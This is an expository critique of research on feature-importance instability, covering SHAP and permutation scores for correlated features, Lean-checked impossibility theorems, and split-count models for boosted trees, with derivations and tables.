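Moving a distance δ in the direction that raises θⱼ and lowers θₖ by the same amount increases the loss by about ½λδ², where λ is the curvature in that direction. If the analyst accepts any model whose loss is within ε of the minimum, a step of δ = √(ε/λ) uses half of this tolerance. The other half covers the approximation error, provided ε is at most 9λ³/K², where K bounds the third derivative of the loss. Steps of this size in opposite directions therefore give two acceptable models, one with j ahead of k and one with k ahead of j.

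For a linear model with squared error and standardized features, the approximation is exact. Moving an amount a from one coefficient to the other raises the mean squared error by 2(1 − ρ)a². In the earlier example, where Y = X1 + X2 plus noise, a tolerance of 0.02 allows these models:

| ρ | Largest a | Most uneven acceptable coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 1.10 and 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 1.32 and 0.68 |
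| 0.99 | 1.00 | 2.00 and 0 |

In every row, some acceptable models rank one feature higher and some rank the other higher. When the true effects are equal, the best model ties the two features exactly, so the slightest change in either direction decides the order. Correlation only affects how uneven the coefficients can get. The theorem that Caraker and colleagues build on this argument assumes equal effects, so it doesn't need the loss to be flat.

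When the error is nearly flat, a ranking can reverse even if the features' true effects differ. If the true coefficients differ by d, a model has to shift more than d/2 from one coefficient to the other to reverse their order, which raises the error by at least (1 − ρ)d²/2. For d = 0.1, this is 0.005 when the features are uncorrelated and 0.00005 when ρ = 0.99. The flatness argument can therefore also cover features that are not exchangeable, which the swapping argument can't. The version for very wide neural networks is only a conjecture.

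However, training may not produce every model within the tolerance. Least-squares estimates, for instance, move along the flat direction only when a new sample shifts them.

### What the computer has checked

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs so that a computer can check every step. Caraker and colleagues report 305 theorems and lemmas checked in Lean, with no steps left unproved. The core theorem assumes the Rashomon property and nothing else about models or training. The check gives strong reason to trust the deduction, but it doesn't establish whether the fits from a particular training procedure have the property.

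Many of the other results depend on axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. The paper has 16 axioms. In their code repository, Caraker and colleagues describe a version with 357 theorems and six axioms, and they list how many axioms each main result uses.

| Result | Axioms | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Core theorem | 0 | Rashomon property, as a hypothesis |
| Impossibility for boosted trees | 3 | Each fit has a leading feature, and every feature leads in some fit |
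| Averaged scores tie within a group | 5 | Also that a feature's score is proportional to how often the trees split on it |

For boosted trees, assuming that every feature leads in some fit is close to assuming the Rashomon property, because the property follows immediately if the leader always outscores the rest of its group.

The original 16 axioms included formulas for how many splits each feature gets, and the six-axiom version uses those same formulas to define "split count". Whether a real program such as XGBoost follows them is an empirical question in both versions, so the shorter list doesn't mean that the results assume less about real software. The paper also gives a small artificial example, with four features in two groups, that satisfies the axioms, which shows that they are consistent but not that they describe real training.

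Writing the proofs in Lean uncovered mistakes. One early axiom stated that in any collection of fits, each feature in a group leads equally often. A collection of identical copies of one fit violates this, so the axioms contradicted each other and any statement could be proved from them. The final version assumes this balance only for the theorems that need it.

Lean checks the formal statement of a theorem and not its description in English. Caraker and colleagues describe one result as showing that mutual information is the "exact boundary" between possible and impossible rankings. (Mutual information is a general measure of dependence that is zero only when two features are independent.) Read literally, this is wrong in both directions:

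- Two independent features with equal effects have no mutual information, yet with fresh data their order is a coin flip.
- If Y equals X1 exactly, with no noise, least squares gives X1 a coefficient of 1 and X2 a coefficient of 0 on every dataset, even at a correlation of 0.99. A faithful, stable and complete ranking then exists despite the dependence.

The formal theorem must therefore be narrower than this description.

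### Is the theorem trivial?

The hypothesis is that two fits rank a pair of features in opposite orders, and the conclusion is that no single ranking matches both. An obvious objection is that the hypothesis and the conclusion are almost the same statement.

Caraker and colleagues largely concede this when they compare their result with Arrow's theorem. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow studied rules that combine voters' rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. He showed that no such rule, even if it uses every ballot, can meet three conditions together: it always respects unanimous preferences, it compares two options using only the voters' rankings of those two, and it avoids giving one voter all the power.

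The feature-ranking theorem requires the ranking to stay the same whatever the fits show. The paper acknowledges that this makes it "trivially impossible" to agree with fits that conflict, and that a general theorem covering both cases would be "a one-line observation, not a theorem". By its own account, its main contributions are the bounds on how unevenly models divide credit and the use of averaging as a remedy.

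The concession seems right for the core theorem. The theorem also applies no matter how rarely fits disagree, since one reversal in a million fits is enough. In least squares with normally distributed noise, the difference between two estimated coefficients can take any value, so every pair of features reverses on some possible dataset, even an uncorrelated pair with a minority share of one in a billion. A perfect ranking of such a pair is impossible, although an almost perfect one is easy to find.

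The symmetry argument is more informative because it gives a specific flip rate, one half. But it applies only to exactly exchangeable features, and few real features are exactly exchangeable. For other pairs, the flip rate can be anywhere from near zero to one half, and finding it requires a calculation or an experiment.

The theorem is still useful because it applies to any score. Replacing SHAP with another single-fit score doesn't help if fits still disagree under the new one. A score that gives every feature the same value in every fit would avoid disagreement, but only because it doesn't depend on the model.

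### The proposed escapes

Caraker and colleagues list three cases in which the impossibility does not apply: the features have zero correlation, training is deterministic and yields a single model, or the algorithm is designed to favor some features over others.

When the data vary, the impossibility still applies to uncorrelated features with equal effects. The flat-loss argument doesn't require ρ > 0. The informal argument against ties doesn't either, because two independent features almost never have a sample correlation of exactly zero.

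Deterministic training removes variation due to the seed, but rankings can still change with the training data. Caraker and colleagues turned off XGBoost's random sampling, so the seed had no effect, and trained 50 models, each on a different random 80% of the rows. They found 45 unstable pairs of features. The highest flip rate was 0.509, which means the models split 24–26 over which feature in the pair ranked higher. Any two of these subsets share about 80% of their rows, so fresh datasets would probably have produced more reversals.

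They describe this instability as "comparable or greater" than what they got by keeping the data fixed and turning on XGBoost's sampling. That is true of the highest flip rate, which was 0.470 in the fixed-data runs. But those runs had more unstable pairs (67), and their rankings agreed less overall.

A built-in preference makes the ranking stable if it is strong enough to outweigh differences between samples. A rule that picks the leftmost column when two splits are equally good is usually too weak, because exact ties are rare with continuous measurements. A much heavier penalty on one feature can be strong enough. The ranking is then stable and faithful to the model, but it partly reflects a choice the analyst made before seeing the data.

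### An impossibility theorem about a single model

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) study SHAP values for one fixed model. Suppose a user sees only a feature's SHAP value for one loan applicant and wants to know whether raising that feature slightly would raise or lower the model's output. They prove that if the class of models is rich enough, no rule for inferring the answer from the SHAP value can be guaranteed to beat random guessing.

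For example, suppose a model's only feature, x, is uniform between −1 and 1. At x = 0, f(x) = x and f(x) = −x both output 0, which is also their average output, so both SHAP values are 0, although one model is rising and the other falling. At other points, changing the function far from x can have the same effect, because it shifts the function's average without affecting its behaviour near x. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any chosen local behaviour and SHAP value, a rich enough class of models contains one with both.

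The theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and the average output. It is linear, roughly, if each feature's score in a model without interactions depends only on that feature's part of the model. Caraker and colleagues wrongly summarize the theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity "cannot coexist". SHAP has both properties and is one of the theorem's main examples.

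Neither theorem implies the other. Bilodeau and colleagues' result doesn't require correlated features, and it applies even to a model that is never retrained. A stable SHAP ranking could therefore still mislead someone about what happens when a feature changes. Their theorem doesn't apply when the model is known to be linear, because SHAP values then show how the output responds to each feature. But linear regression is the simplest case in which new data can reverse a ranking.

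## How SHAP and permutation scores divide shared information

The main importance scores differ in how they treat information that two features share. In a linear model with two features, the choice of score can greatly change how much credit each feature gets, but not which one ranks first in a given fit. So if refitting such a model reverses the features under one of these scores, it reverses them under the others too.

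### Two ways to replace a value

Suppose a fitted model is f = b1·X1 + b2·X2, where both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1 and have correlation ρ. The coefficients b1 and b2 are estimates of the true coefficients β1 and β2, and they vary from fit to fit.

Permutation importance and SHAP both need a stand-in when they remove X1. A marginal score draws the stand-in from all values of X1 and ignores X2. A conditional score draws it from the values of X1 that occur together with the row's value of X2. If ρ = 0.9 and X2 = 2, the marginal stand-ins have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the conditional ones have mean 1.8 and standard deviation 0.44. (Many authors write "interventional" for marginal and "observational" for conditional.)

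Replacing X1 with a stand-in X1′ changes the prediction by b1(X1′ − X1). If the model's errors are uncorrelated with both features, the mean squared error rises by b1² times the average of (X1′ − X1)². A marginal stand-in is independent of X1, so this average is 2 and the permutation score is

2·b1².

Ordinary least squares makes the errors uncorrelated with the features on the training data, and Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, prove the formula for that case. With a conditional stand-in, X1 and X1′ both scatter around ρ·X2 with variance 1 − ρ². The average is then 2(1 − ρ²), and the score is

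2·b1²(1 − ρ²).

Another option is to drop X1 and refit the model, which lets X2 take over as much of X1's role as it can. With unlimited data, the refitted model loses only β1(X1 − ρX2), so the error rises by

β1²(1 − ρ²).

This is half the conditional permutation score for the same coefficient, because a randomly drawn replacement value adds noise as well as removing information. In *Feature Importance*, Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023) give the general form for linear models as the squared coefficient times the part of the feature's variance that the other features don't explain. On the training data, least squares gives the same expression with b1 and the sample correlation.

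SHAP needs the expected output for each set of known features.

| Known features | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| X1 | b1·x1 | (b1 + ρb2)·x1 |
| X2 | b2·x2 | (b2 + ρb1)·x2 |
| Both | b1·x1 + b2·x2 | b1·x1 + b2·x2 |

In the marginal column, X1 adds b1·x1 whether it comes first or second, so its SHAP value is b1·x1. In the conditional column, it adds (b1 + ρb2)·x1 if it comes first and b1·x1 − ρb1·x2 if it comes second. The average of the two is

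b1·x1 + (ρ/2)(b2·x1 − b1·x2).

So X1 gains half the credit for what it implies about X2, and loses half the credit for what X2 implies about it.

### The same order in every fit

Marginal SHAP and marginal permutation importance rank these features by absolute coefficient. The formulas above show that conditional permutation importance and the training-data refit score do the same. Deriving the ranking for conditional SHAP takes one more step.

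Call the two conditional SHAP values φ1 and φ2. Their sum is f, and their difference is (b1 + ρb2)·X1 − (b2 + ρb1)·X2. For any two variables, the difference of their variances equals the covariance of their sum with their difference. The covariance of f with X1 is b1 + ρb2, and with X2 it is b2 + ρb1, so

Var(φ1) − Var(φ2) = (b1 + ρb2)² − (b2 + ρb1)² = (b1² − b2²)(1 − ρ²).

Both values are normally distributed with mean zero, so the one with the larger variance also has the larger mean absolute value. When |ρ| < 1, that value again belongs to the feature with the larger absolute coefficient.

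In the earlier example with equal effects and ρ = 0.99, one sample might give coefficients of 1.7 and 0.3, and the next 0.3 and 1.7. The table gives the scores of X1 and X2 in the first fit, and the scores the same coefficients would produce at lower correlations.

| Score (X1, X2) | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP, mean absolute | 1.36, 0.24 | 1.36, 0.24 | 1.36, 0.24 |
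| Conditional SHAP, mean absolute | 1.36, 0.24 | 0.95, 0.75 | 0.82, 0.79 |
| Marginal permutation | 5.78, 0.18 | 5.78, 0.18 | 5.78, 0.18 |
| Conditional permutation | 5.78, 0.18 | 1.10, 0.034 | 0.115, 0.0036 |
| Drop and refit, training data | 2.89, 0.09 | 0.55, 0.017 | 0.058, 0.0018 |

In the next sample, the two numbers in every cell trade places. All five scores therefore have the same flip rate, and the least-squares formula for the gap-to-noise ratio applies to each.

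Scoring each feature on its own doesn't help either. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses "marginal" in a different sense, defining "marginal importance" as the improvement from using one feature alone instead of predicting a constant. For least squares on the training data, this is (b1 + ρb2)² for X1 and (b2 + ρb1)² for X2, and the difference is again (b1² − b2²)(1 − ρ²).

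The conditional scores of the two features draw closer as the correlation rises. Conditional SHAP values converge because each feature's share of the total credit approaches half. Conditional permutation scores keep their ratio of about 32 to 1, but both shrink towards zero because neither feature adds much once the model has the other.

The choice between marginal and conditional SHAP affects how large a reversal looks. For two features with equal effects, the typical gap between marginal SHAP scores grows tenfold from ρ = 0 to ρ = 0.99, as does the gap between the coefficients. Under conditional SHAP, the gap shrinks about fivefold over the same range. A reader may well treat features scored 0.82 and 0.79 as tied, whereas 1.36 and 0.24 look clearly different. But conditional SHAP doesn't help if the analyst publishes only the ranks.

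### Where the shared order breaks down

The permutation formulas assume that errors are uncorrelated with the features. A fitted model's errors on new data violate this assumption because the estimated coefficients differ from the true ones. On a very large test set, the conditional permutation score of X1 is 2·b1·β1(1 − ρ²), so the ranking of X1 and X2 depends on whether b1·β1 or b2·β2 is larger.

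This can make the ranking steadier. In the earlier example with 1,000 training rows, ρ = 0.9 and true coefficients of 0.55 and 0.45, the minority share falls from 24% to about 8%. The improvement comes from the test rows, which carry new information about the true coefficients. Adding those rows to the training data would help more. With marginal permutation importance, the minority share falls only to about 23%. If the true effects are equal, both methods still reverse the order half the time.

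A third feature can also make marginal and conditional permutation rank two features differently. Suppose b1 = 1 and b2 = 0.8, and a third feature has a correlation of 0.9 with X1 and none with X2. Marginal permutation gives X1 a score of 2 and X2 a score of 1.28. Conditional permutation multiplies X1's score by 0.19, the share of its variance that the third feature leaves unexplained, so X1 falls to 0.38 and X2 ranks first. This can't happen between two exchangeable features, because they are equally predictable from the rest, so conditional permutation still ranks them by the absolute values of their coefficients.

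### Shuffling and implausible inputs

Shuffling one of two collinear features produces combinations of values that rarely or never occur. In tumour data, it can pair a radius of 18 millimetres with the perimeter of a tumour whose radius is 10. A linear model extends the same straight line to such inputs, but a flexible model can predict almost anything there, because the training data barely constrain it.

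For example, suppose Y = X1 plus noise, with ρ = 0.99, and one model predicts x1 while a second predicts x1 + (x1 − x2)². On real data x1 − x2 is small, so the extra term raises the mean squared error by only 0.0012. A marginal shuffle of X2 increases the variance of x1 − x2 to 2 and raises the second model's error by about 12. X2 therefore scores 0 in the first model and about 12 in the second, although the two predict almost equally well. Conditional permutation gives X2 a score of 0 in both because it preserves the features' joint distribution.

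Hooker and Mentch tested this in simulations with ten features, only two of which were correlated, with a correlation of 0.9. Those two had true coefficients of 1, the same as three of the uncorrelated features. With 2,000 rows, permutation scores from random forests and neural networks ranked the correlated pair above those three, and often above a feature with a coefficient of 1.2. When all the features were independent, the ranking followed the true coefficients. Linear models gave the correct average ranking in both settings.

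They then trained models on data where Y depended only on X1 and looked at the predictions outside the diagonal band where the data lay. In a tree, the leaf that covers an empty corner must also contain training points. Some trees had leaves that extended from the data into the corners along X1, and others had leaves that extended along X2. The forest's predictions in the corners therefore depended on X2, even though X2 had no effect on Y. Among 100 neural networks, the predictions varied much more in the empty regions than near the data.

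This kind of disagreement adds to the noise σ in marginal scores, so it could increase flips. It can also affect marginal SHAP, which evaluates the model at mixed inputs too. But Hooker and Mentch averaged over repeated simulations to study bias and did not count flips, so their results don't show how many it adds.

They also predicted hourly bike rentals from 14 features. Temperature looked important when they shuffled it in a trained forest, but quite unimportant when they retrained the forest after shuffling. Extrapolation may explain part of this, but retraining also lets the forest use other columns, such as the season, in place of temperature. So the disagreement alone doesn't prove that the first score was wrong.

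In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) call methods based on unrestricted shuffling flawed. Their alternatives include a conditional version of model reliance and a method that uses knockoffs, which are synthetic features built to preserve the correlations in the data. They report that these approaches reduce or eliminate extrapolation. The linear calculation suggests that this would not be enough to stabilize a ranking, because the order can change between fits even when every evaluated input is realistic.

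### Credit for a feature the model never uses

Conditional SHAP, by contrast, can credit a feature the model doesn't use. If b2 = 0, its value for X2 is (ρ/2)·b1·x2, which isn't zero unless the features are uncorrelated or b1 is also zero. Conditional permutation importance doesn't have this problem, because changing an unused input never changes a prediction.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) illustrates the effect with two binary features that are always equal and a model that outputs the first. Conditional SHAP splits the credit evenly between them, while marginal SHAP gives it all to the first. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (Owen and Prieur, 2016) calculates a related score, which divides up the variance of the output, for normally distributed features. If two features have correlation ρ and the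 model uses only one, the unused feature gets ρ²/2 of the variance, or 49% at ρ = 0.99. Owen and Prieur consider an even split reasonable when two features determine each other exactly, because the output can then be written as a function of either one.

Under conditional SHAP, a feature the model doesn't use can approach but not overtake the one it does use when there are only two features, but it can rank first when there are three. Suppose a model adds two independent standardized debts, X1 and X2, and the analyst also includes their total, X3, in the explanation. The total alone determines the output. Averaging over all feature orders gives each feature a score of half its own value. The total varies more than either debt, so conditional SHAP ranks it first even though the model doesn't use it.

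The analyst's choice of which features to explain can therefore change the ranking without any refit. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) prove in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that this can happen when the added feature is an exact copy of another. In the model A + 1.5·B, with A and B independent and standardized, B ranks first. If the analyst adds a copy of B to the features being explained, conditional SHAP gives half of B's credit to the copy. The scores for A, B and the copy are then in the ratio 1 to 0.75 to 0.75, so A ranks first, although every prediction is unchanged.

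A related problem arises when analysts use Shapley scores to choose features. *MinShap* (2026) describes a chain in which X1 influences X2, X2 influences X3 and X3 influences Y. Once the model has X3, the other two features add nothing. But if X1 and the noise at each step have variance 1, a Shapley division of the explained variance gives X1 11%, X2 28% and X3 61%. X1 and X2 get credit because Shapley scores average over the orders in which features can be added to the model, and in some of those orders they come before X3.

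### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing and colleagues argue that marginal scores are right in principle. They distinguish a person's real characteristics, which may influence one another in unknown ways, from the numbers entered into a program, which are the only causes of its output. To find the effect of one input, they would set it to a value and leave the distribution of the other inputs unchanged, as the marginal calculation does. On this view, the marginal expectations that Lundberg and Lee used to approximate SHAP are better than the conditional expectations they used to define it.

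*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) derives conditional rather than marginal values for dependent features and aims to approximate them more accurately. The argument for conditional values is that marginal scores evaluate a model at points where no data exist.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice between marginal and conditional scores depends on the purpose. They recommend marginal scores, which are "true to the model", for explaining how a bank's model reached its decision, and conditional scores, which are "true to the data", for finding genes that affect a disease.

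Their lending experiment supports this less than it seems to. They trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, then set each applicant's features to their means one at a time, in order of SHAP value. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster when the features were ordered by marginal SHAP values. But in this model, a feature's marginal SHAP value is exactly the change in log odds from setting that feature to its mean, so ranking by it had to give the fastest fall.

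In the gene experiment, Chen and colleagues used real activity measurements for 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso and ranked the genes by each kind of SHAP. Neither score uses the identity of the 40 genes, so those genes provide an independent check on the rankings. At every cutoff, the conditional ranking included more of the 40. The lasso tends to pick one gene from a correlated group, and conditional SHAP gives some credit to the others.

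Replacing the lasso with an elastic net, a linear model whose penalty spreads weight across correlated features, also improved marginal scores. So an analyst can share credit within a correlated group by changing either the score or the model.

Another of their examples shows why crediting unused features can be useful. They used age, income, blood pressure and waist size to predict five-year mortality for 25,535 people in a US health survey. Body mass index was not in the model, but conditional SHAP still gave it importance because it is correlated with the inputs. Conditional SHAP could also reveal that a model relies on a proxy for a characteristic its developers deliberately left out, though it would not show that the model takes that characteristic as an input.

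Kumar and colleagues reject both conditional and marginal scores as general solutions. Conditional scores require a model of how all the features depend on one another, and they change when features are added or removed. Marginal scores depend on the model's behaviour at unrealistic inputs, which someone can exploit. Kumar and colleagues cite Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on realistic data but behave differently on the artificial inputs that a common SHAP program creates, so the resulting explanations made the models look fair.

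*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) objects to the labels, arguing that conditional SHAP is true to both the model and the data. That seems right in that conditional values are averages of the model's own outputs, but they can't show which inputs the model uses. The paper recommends marginal values for a court and conditional ones for a hospital, which is close to Chen and colleagues' advice.

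Verdinelli and Wasserman dispute a different claim, that Shapley values solve the problem of correlated features. They analyze importance in the population, where a feature's Shapley score is the loss from leaving it out, averaged over many smaller models. If d features are identical and only one of them, X1, affects the outcome, the leave-out score of X1 is zero and its Shapley score is its squared coefficient divided by d. Either score can lead a reader to think X1 hardly matters.

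In their opposite example, X1 has no effect of its own, and each of the d − 1 copies has coefficient γ. They give X1 a Shapley score of γ²d², which can't be right because the scores of all the features must add up to the explained variance, γ²(d − 1)². An equal share is γ²(d − 1)²/d. With ten features and γ = 1, this is 8.1, whereas their formula gives 100. Their argument still holds, since X1 gets substantial credit without having any effect.

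Verdinelli and Wasserman recommend dividing a feature's leave-out score by the variance in that feature that the other features don't explain. In a linear model this recovers the squared coefficient, which doesn't depend on the correlation. But the estimate of it does, because it is as unstable as the estimated coefficients. They accept this and would rather report that the importance can't be estimated than let the correlation change its definition.

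Work from 2026 has not settled on one score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats the two versions of SHAP as answering different questions, namely how the prediction changes if someone sets a feature and what prediction to expect after observing it. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent releases of TreeSHAP, the standard SHAP program for tree models, use marginal scores by default. It aims to provide confidence intervals with established guarantees, which it says existing packages for conditional Shapley importance lack. With either version of SHAP, such intervals could show an analyst that the data don't support a strict ranking.

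For two collinear features with similar effects, this dispute matters more for the size of the scores than for how stable their order is. Chen and colleagues' practical advice therefore seems sound, but an analyst who follows it still has to refit the model and check whether the ranking changes.

### Does conditional SHAP escape the impossibility?

Caraker and colleagues extend their impossibility theorem to conditional SHAP, assuming that two features have equal causal effects and symmetric positions in the causal graph (the diagram of which variables influence which). The proof applies their earlier swapping argument to conditional scores.

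That argument holds only if the features are exchangeable, and features with equal effects in a symmetric diagram may not be. Suppose a one-unit increase in either X1 or X2 raises the outcome by one unit, but X1 has twice the standard deviation of X2. X1 then has the larger conditional SHAP score in any sufficiently large sample, even if the diagram is symmetric.

The theorem also applies only if some model gives the features different scores. At ρ = 1 no such model exists for conditional SHAP, because features that determine each other exactly always get the same value, as Owen and Prieur show for the variance-based version. Marginal SHAP can still rank either feature first, as it does for the models 2·X1 and 2·X2. Just below perfect correlation, conditional SHAP rankings also start to reverse, though the differences in score are tiny.

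Caraker and colleagues write that conditional SHAP can resolve the ranking of two correlated features when their effects are unequal. In a least-squares model with only two features, conditional SHAP has no advantage over marginal SHAP even then, because both methods rank the features correctly in exactly the same fits.

Their experiment on this point doesn't test conditional SHAP. They trained XGBoost models and compared what they call marginal TreeSHAP with the interventional mode of shap, the standard SHAP package. They concluded that switching to conditional SHAP brings no benefit, while acknowledging that the interventional mode does not exactly implement it. In fact, the interventional mode computes marginal scores, which Janzing and colleagues defend over conditional ones.

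The labels may even be reversed. If "marginal TreeSHAP" means the package's older mode, which follows the paths in each tree, Kumar and colleagues classify that mode as an estimate of conditional SHAP. The estimate is rough and can't give credit to features that the trees never use. A proper test would apply an estimator designed for conditional SHAP to the same fits.

The experiment shows that the two modes don't always order the pair the same way for boosted trees. In one setting with slightly unequal effects, the reported flip rates correspond to 7 of 20 models ranking the pair in the less common order under one mode and 4 of 20 under the other. The modes must therefore have disagreed on at least three models.

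Knowing which feature causes the other can break the symmetry. Kumar and colleagues describe asymmetric Shapley values, a variant by Frye and colleagues that considers only orders in which causes come before their effects. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) argues for them using genetic data. If X1 is known to cause X2, X1 always comes first and gets (b1 + ρb2)·x1, which leaves b2(x2 − ρx1) for X2. At ρ = 0.99, coefficients of 1.7 for X1 and 0.3 for X2 give mean absolute scores of 1.59 and 0.03, and coefficients of 0.3 and 1.7 give 1.58 and 0.19. X1 ranks first both times because the assumed causal order largely determines the ranking. An analyst who assumed that X2 causes X1 would get an equally stable ranking with X2 first.

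## What the theory predicts for boosted trees, the lasso, forests and neural networks

In a linear model with two features, the fitted coefficients determine the ranking, and the choice of importance score hardly matters. Other training algorithms split importance between collinear features differently. Caraker and colleagues summarize each algorithm by the ratio, within one fit, of the leading feature's score to the score of another feature in the same correlated group.

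| Model | Predicted ratio | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 1/(1 − ρ²), later corrected to 1/(1 − αρ²) | Each tree fits the errors left by earlier trees |
| Lasso | Infinite | The penalty keeps one feature per group |
| Random forest of T trees | 1 plus a term that shrinks like 1/√T | Trees are independent |
| Neural network | No formula | Random starting weights |

The ratios predict how large a reversal looks but not how often it happens, because each ratio describes one fit and the flip rate compares two. If the same feature always leads, the flip rate is zero even when the ratio is 10. If the leader changes at random, the flip rate is 50% even when the ratio is only 1.001.

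### The first choice in boosting

The first boosted tree picks the feature whose split reduces the error most. Features in a collinear group reduce it almost equally, so the choice among them depends on small accidents of sampling. The program then multiplies the tree's predictions by the learning rate, usually a number well below 1, and subtracts them from the target. The next tree fits the remainder, called the residual, which contains less of the signal the group shares. Every feature in the group is therefore less useful to that tree.

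In *First-Mover Bias*, Caraker and colleagues argue that the chosen feature keeps a slight advantage in the residual, so later trees tend to pick it again and the credit concentrates on it over hundreds of trees.

But the algebra points the other way when two features have equal effects. Take a simplified form of boosting in which each step is a regression on a single feature, and let Y = A + B plus noise, where A and B have variance 1 and correlation ρ. Each step picks the feature with the larger covariance with the residual. At the start both covariances are 1 + ρ. If the first step picks A, with learning rate η, they become

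A: (1 + ρ)(1 − η), B: (1 + ρ)(1 − ηρ).

B now has the larger value, because the step lowered it by only ρ times as much as it lowered A's. With ρ = 0.9 and η = 0.1, the values are 1.710 for A and 1.729 for B, so the second step picks B. Every step lowers the chosen feature's value more than the other's, so neither can build up a lasting lead. Caraker and colleagues concede in an appendix that no concentration arises in this case.

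Their worked example instead has Y = A plus noise, so B has no effect of its own. After a first step on A, the gains (squared covariances) are (1 − η)² for A and ρ²(1 − η)² for B. A's gain is larger by a factor of 1/ρ², or 1.23 at ρ = 0.9, so A is chosen again. But A led by the same factor before the first step, so it is chosen again because it is the real cause, not because it was chosen first. If the first step had used B, A's lead would have grown to a factor of 1.29.

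So something missing from the linear example must concentrate credit in real boosted trees. Caraker and colleagues suggest three candidates: splits at thresholds, deep trees in which the root feature affects which features are useful lower down, and random column sampling, which can give one feature an advantage by chance. They derive none of these effects, so the case for the mechanism rests on their simulations, in which concentration grows with the number of trees in a single model.

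### The split-count model

*The Attribution Impossibility* turns the idea into numbers by assuming how often the trees split on each feature. With T trees and a first-chosen feature j₁, the counts are

n(j₁) = T/(2 − ρ²), n(k) = (1 − ρ²)T/(2 − ρ²) for every other k in the group.

The argument is that once the model has used j₁, only a share 1 − ρ² of k's variance is new. In every later tree, j₁ has strength 1 and k has strength 1 − ρ², so the model chooses j₁ over k in a share 1/(2 − ρ²) of those trees.

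This discounts k for what it shares with j₁ but doesn't discount j₁ for having already been fitted. In the linear example with a learning rate of 1, B's covariance with the residual does fall to 1 − ρ², but A's falls to zero.

The counts also don't add up for groups of more than two. Their sum is

T × [1 + (m − 1)(1 − ρ²)]/(2 − ρ²)

for a group of m features. This equals T when m = 2. When m = 5 it is 1.48T at ρ = 0.9 and 2.29T at ρ = 0.5, although T one-split trees make only T splits in total. The artificial example that shows the axioms to be consistent has groups of two, where the problem can't appear. Replacing the denominator with 1 + (m − 1)(1 − ρ²) would fix the sum and leave the ratio between the features as it was.

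Each model has only one first-chosen feature, the one at the root of the first tree. Oddly, the axioms give equal counts to the members of every group that doesn't contain it, so in a model with ten groups, nine would have exact ties among all their members.

If scores are proportional to split counts, the ratio of scores is

[T/(2 − ρ²)] / [(1 − ρ²)T/(2 − ρ²)] = 1/(1 − ρ²),

which grows without limit as ρ approaches 1. Caraker and colleagues checked the proportionality on the breast cancer data by dividing each feature's SHAP score by its split count. The result varied with a standard deviation of 35% of its mean for one-split trees and 66% for trees of depth 6. They accordingly call the ratio an order-of-magnitude prediction.

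### The flip rate for a group

The same model gives a flip rate for features with symmetric roles. Suppose each of the m features in a group is equally likely to come first. Feature j then ranks strictly above k only when j comes first, which has probability 1/m, and the reverse has the same probability. Two independent fits therefore put them in strictly opposite orders with probability

2 × (1/m) × (1/m) = 2/m².

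The flip rate is 50% for a pair and 8% for a group of five. In a group of m features, j and k tie in a fraction (m − 2)/m of fits. Breaking those ties at random puts j ahead with probability 1/m + (m − 2)/(2m) = 1/2, which brings the flip rate back to 1/2 for any m.

Real SHAP scores seldom tie exactly, so 1/2 is the relevant figure for fits on fresh data. That figure follows from exchangeability alone, so the split-count model adds only the size of the gap.

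It also limits how well two fits can agree. Caraker and colleagues bound the Spearman correlation between two fits' rankings of all P features by 1 − 3m²/(P³ − P) when the fits start with different features from the same group of m. For groups of five, the upper bound is 0.991 with 20 features and 0.9994 with 50, so it rules out very little.

### Prediction and measurement by tree depth

A one-split tree can't capture all of a feature's signal. If the feature is normal with variance σ², the best single split is at its mean, and the tree replaces every value with one of two averages, ±σ√(2/π). These averages have variance (2/π)σ², so the split captures about 64% of the variance. Caraker and colleagues therefore correct the ratio to 1/(1 − αρ²), with α near 2/π for one-split trees.

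They then measured split-count ratios in XGBoost models with 100 trees, trained on 2,000 rows with ten features in two groups of five. They ran each setting with 30 seeds.

| | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.7 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(1 − ρ²) | 1.10 | 1.33 | 1.96 | 5.26 | 10.26 |
| 1/(1 − αρ²), α = 2/π | 1.06 | 1.19 | 1.45 | 2.07 | 2.35 |
| Measured, depth 1 | 1.28 | 1.32 | 1.42 | 1.99 | 2.16 |
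| Measured, depth 3 | 1.19 | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
| Measured, depth 6 | 1.65 | 1.67 | 1.74 | 1.90 | 2.03 |
| Measured, depth 10 | 2.23 | 2.25 | 2.28 | 2.49 | 2.62 |

At ρ = 0.9, the original formula predicts 5.26, but the measurements range from 1.30 to 2.49. At ρ = 0.95, the prediction is roughly four to eight times too high.

The correction works much better for one-split trees. The best-fitting α, 0.60, gives an R² of 0.89 on the five measurements, and α = 2/π gives 0.84. But the correction removes the main result, that the ratio diverges as ρ approaches 1. The corrected ratio instead approaches 1/(1 − 2/π), or about 2.75.

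The derivation of 2/π is also weaker than the fit suggests, because it covers only a single split. A boosted model splits the same feature many times at different thresholds, and three well-placed splits would capture 88% of a normal feature's variance.

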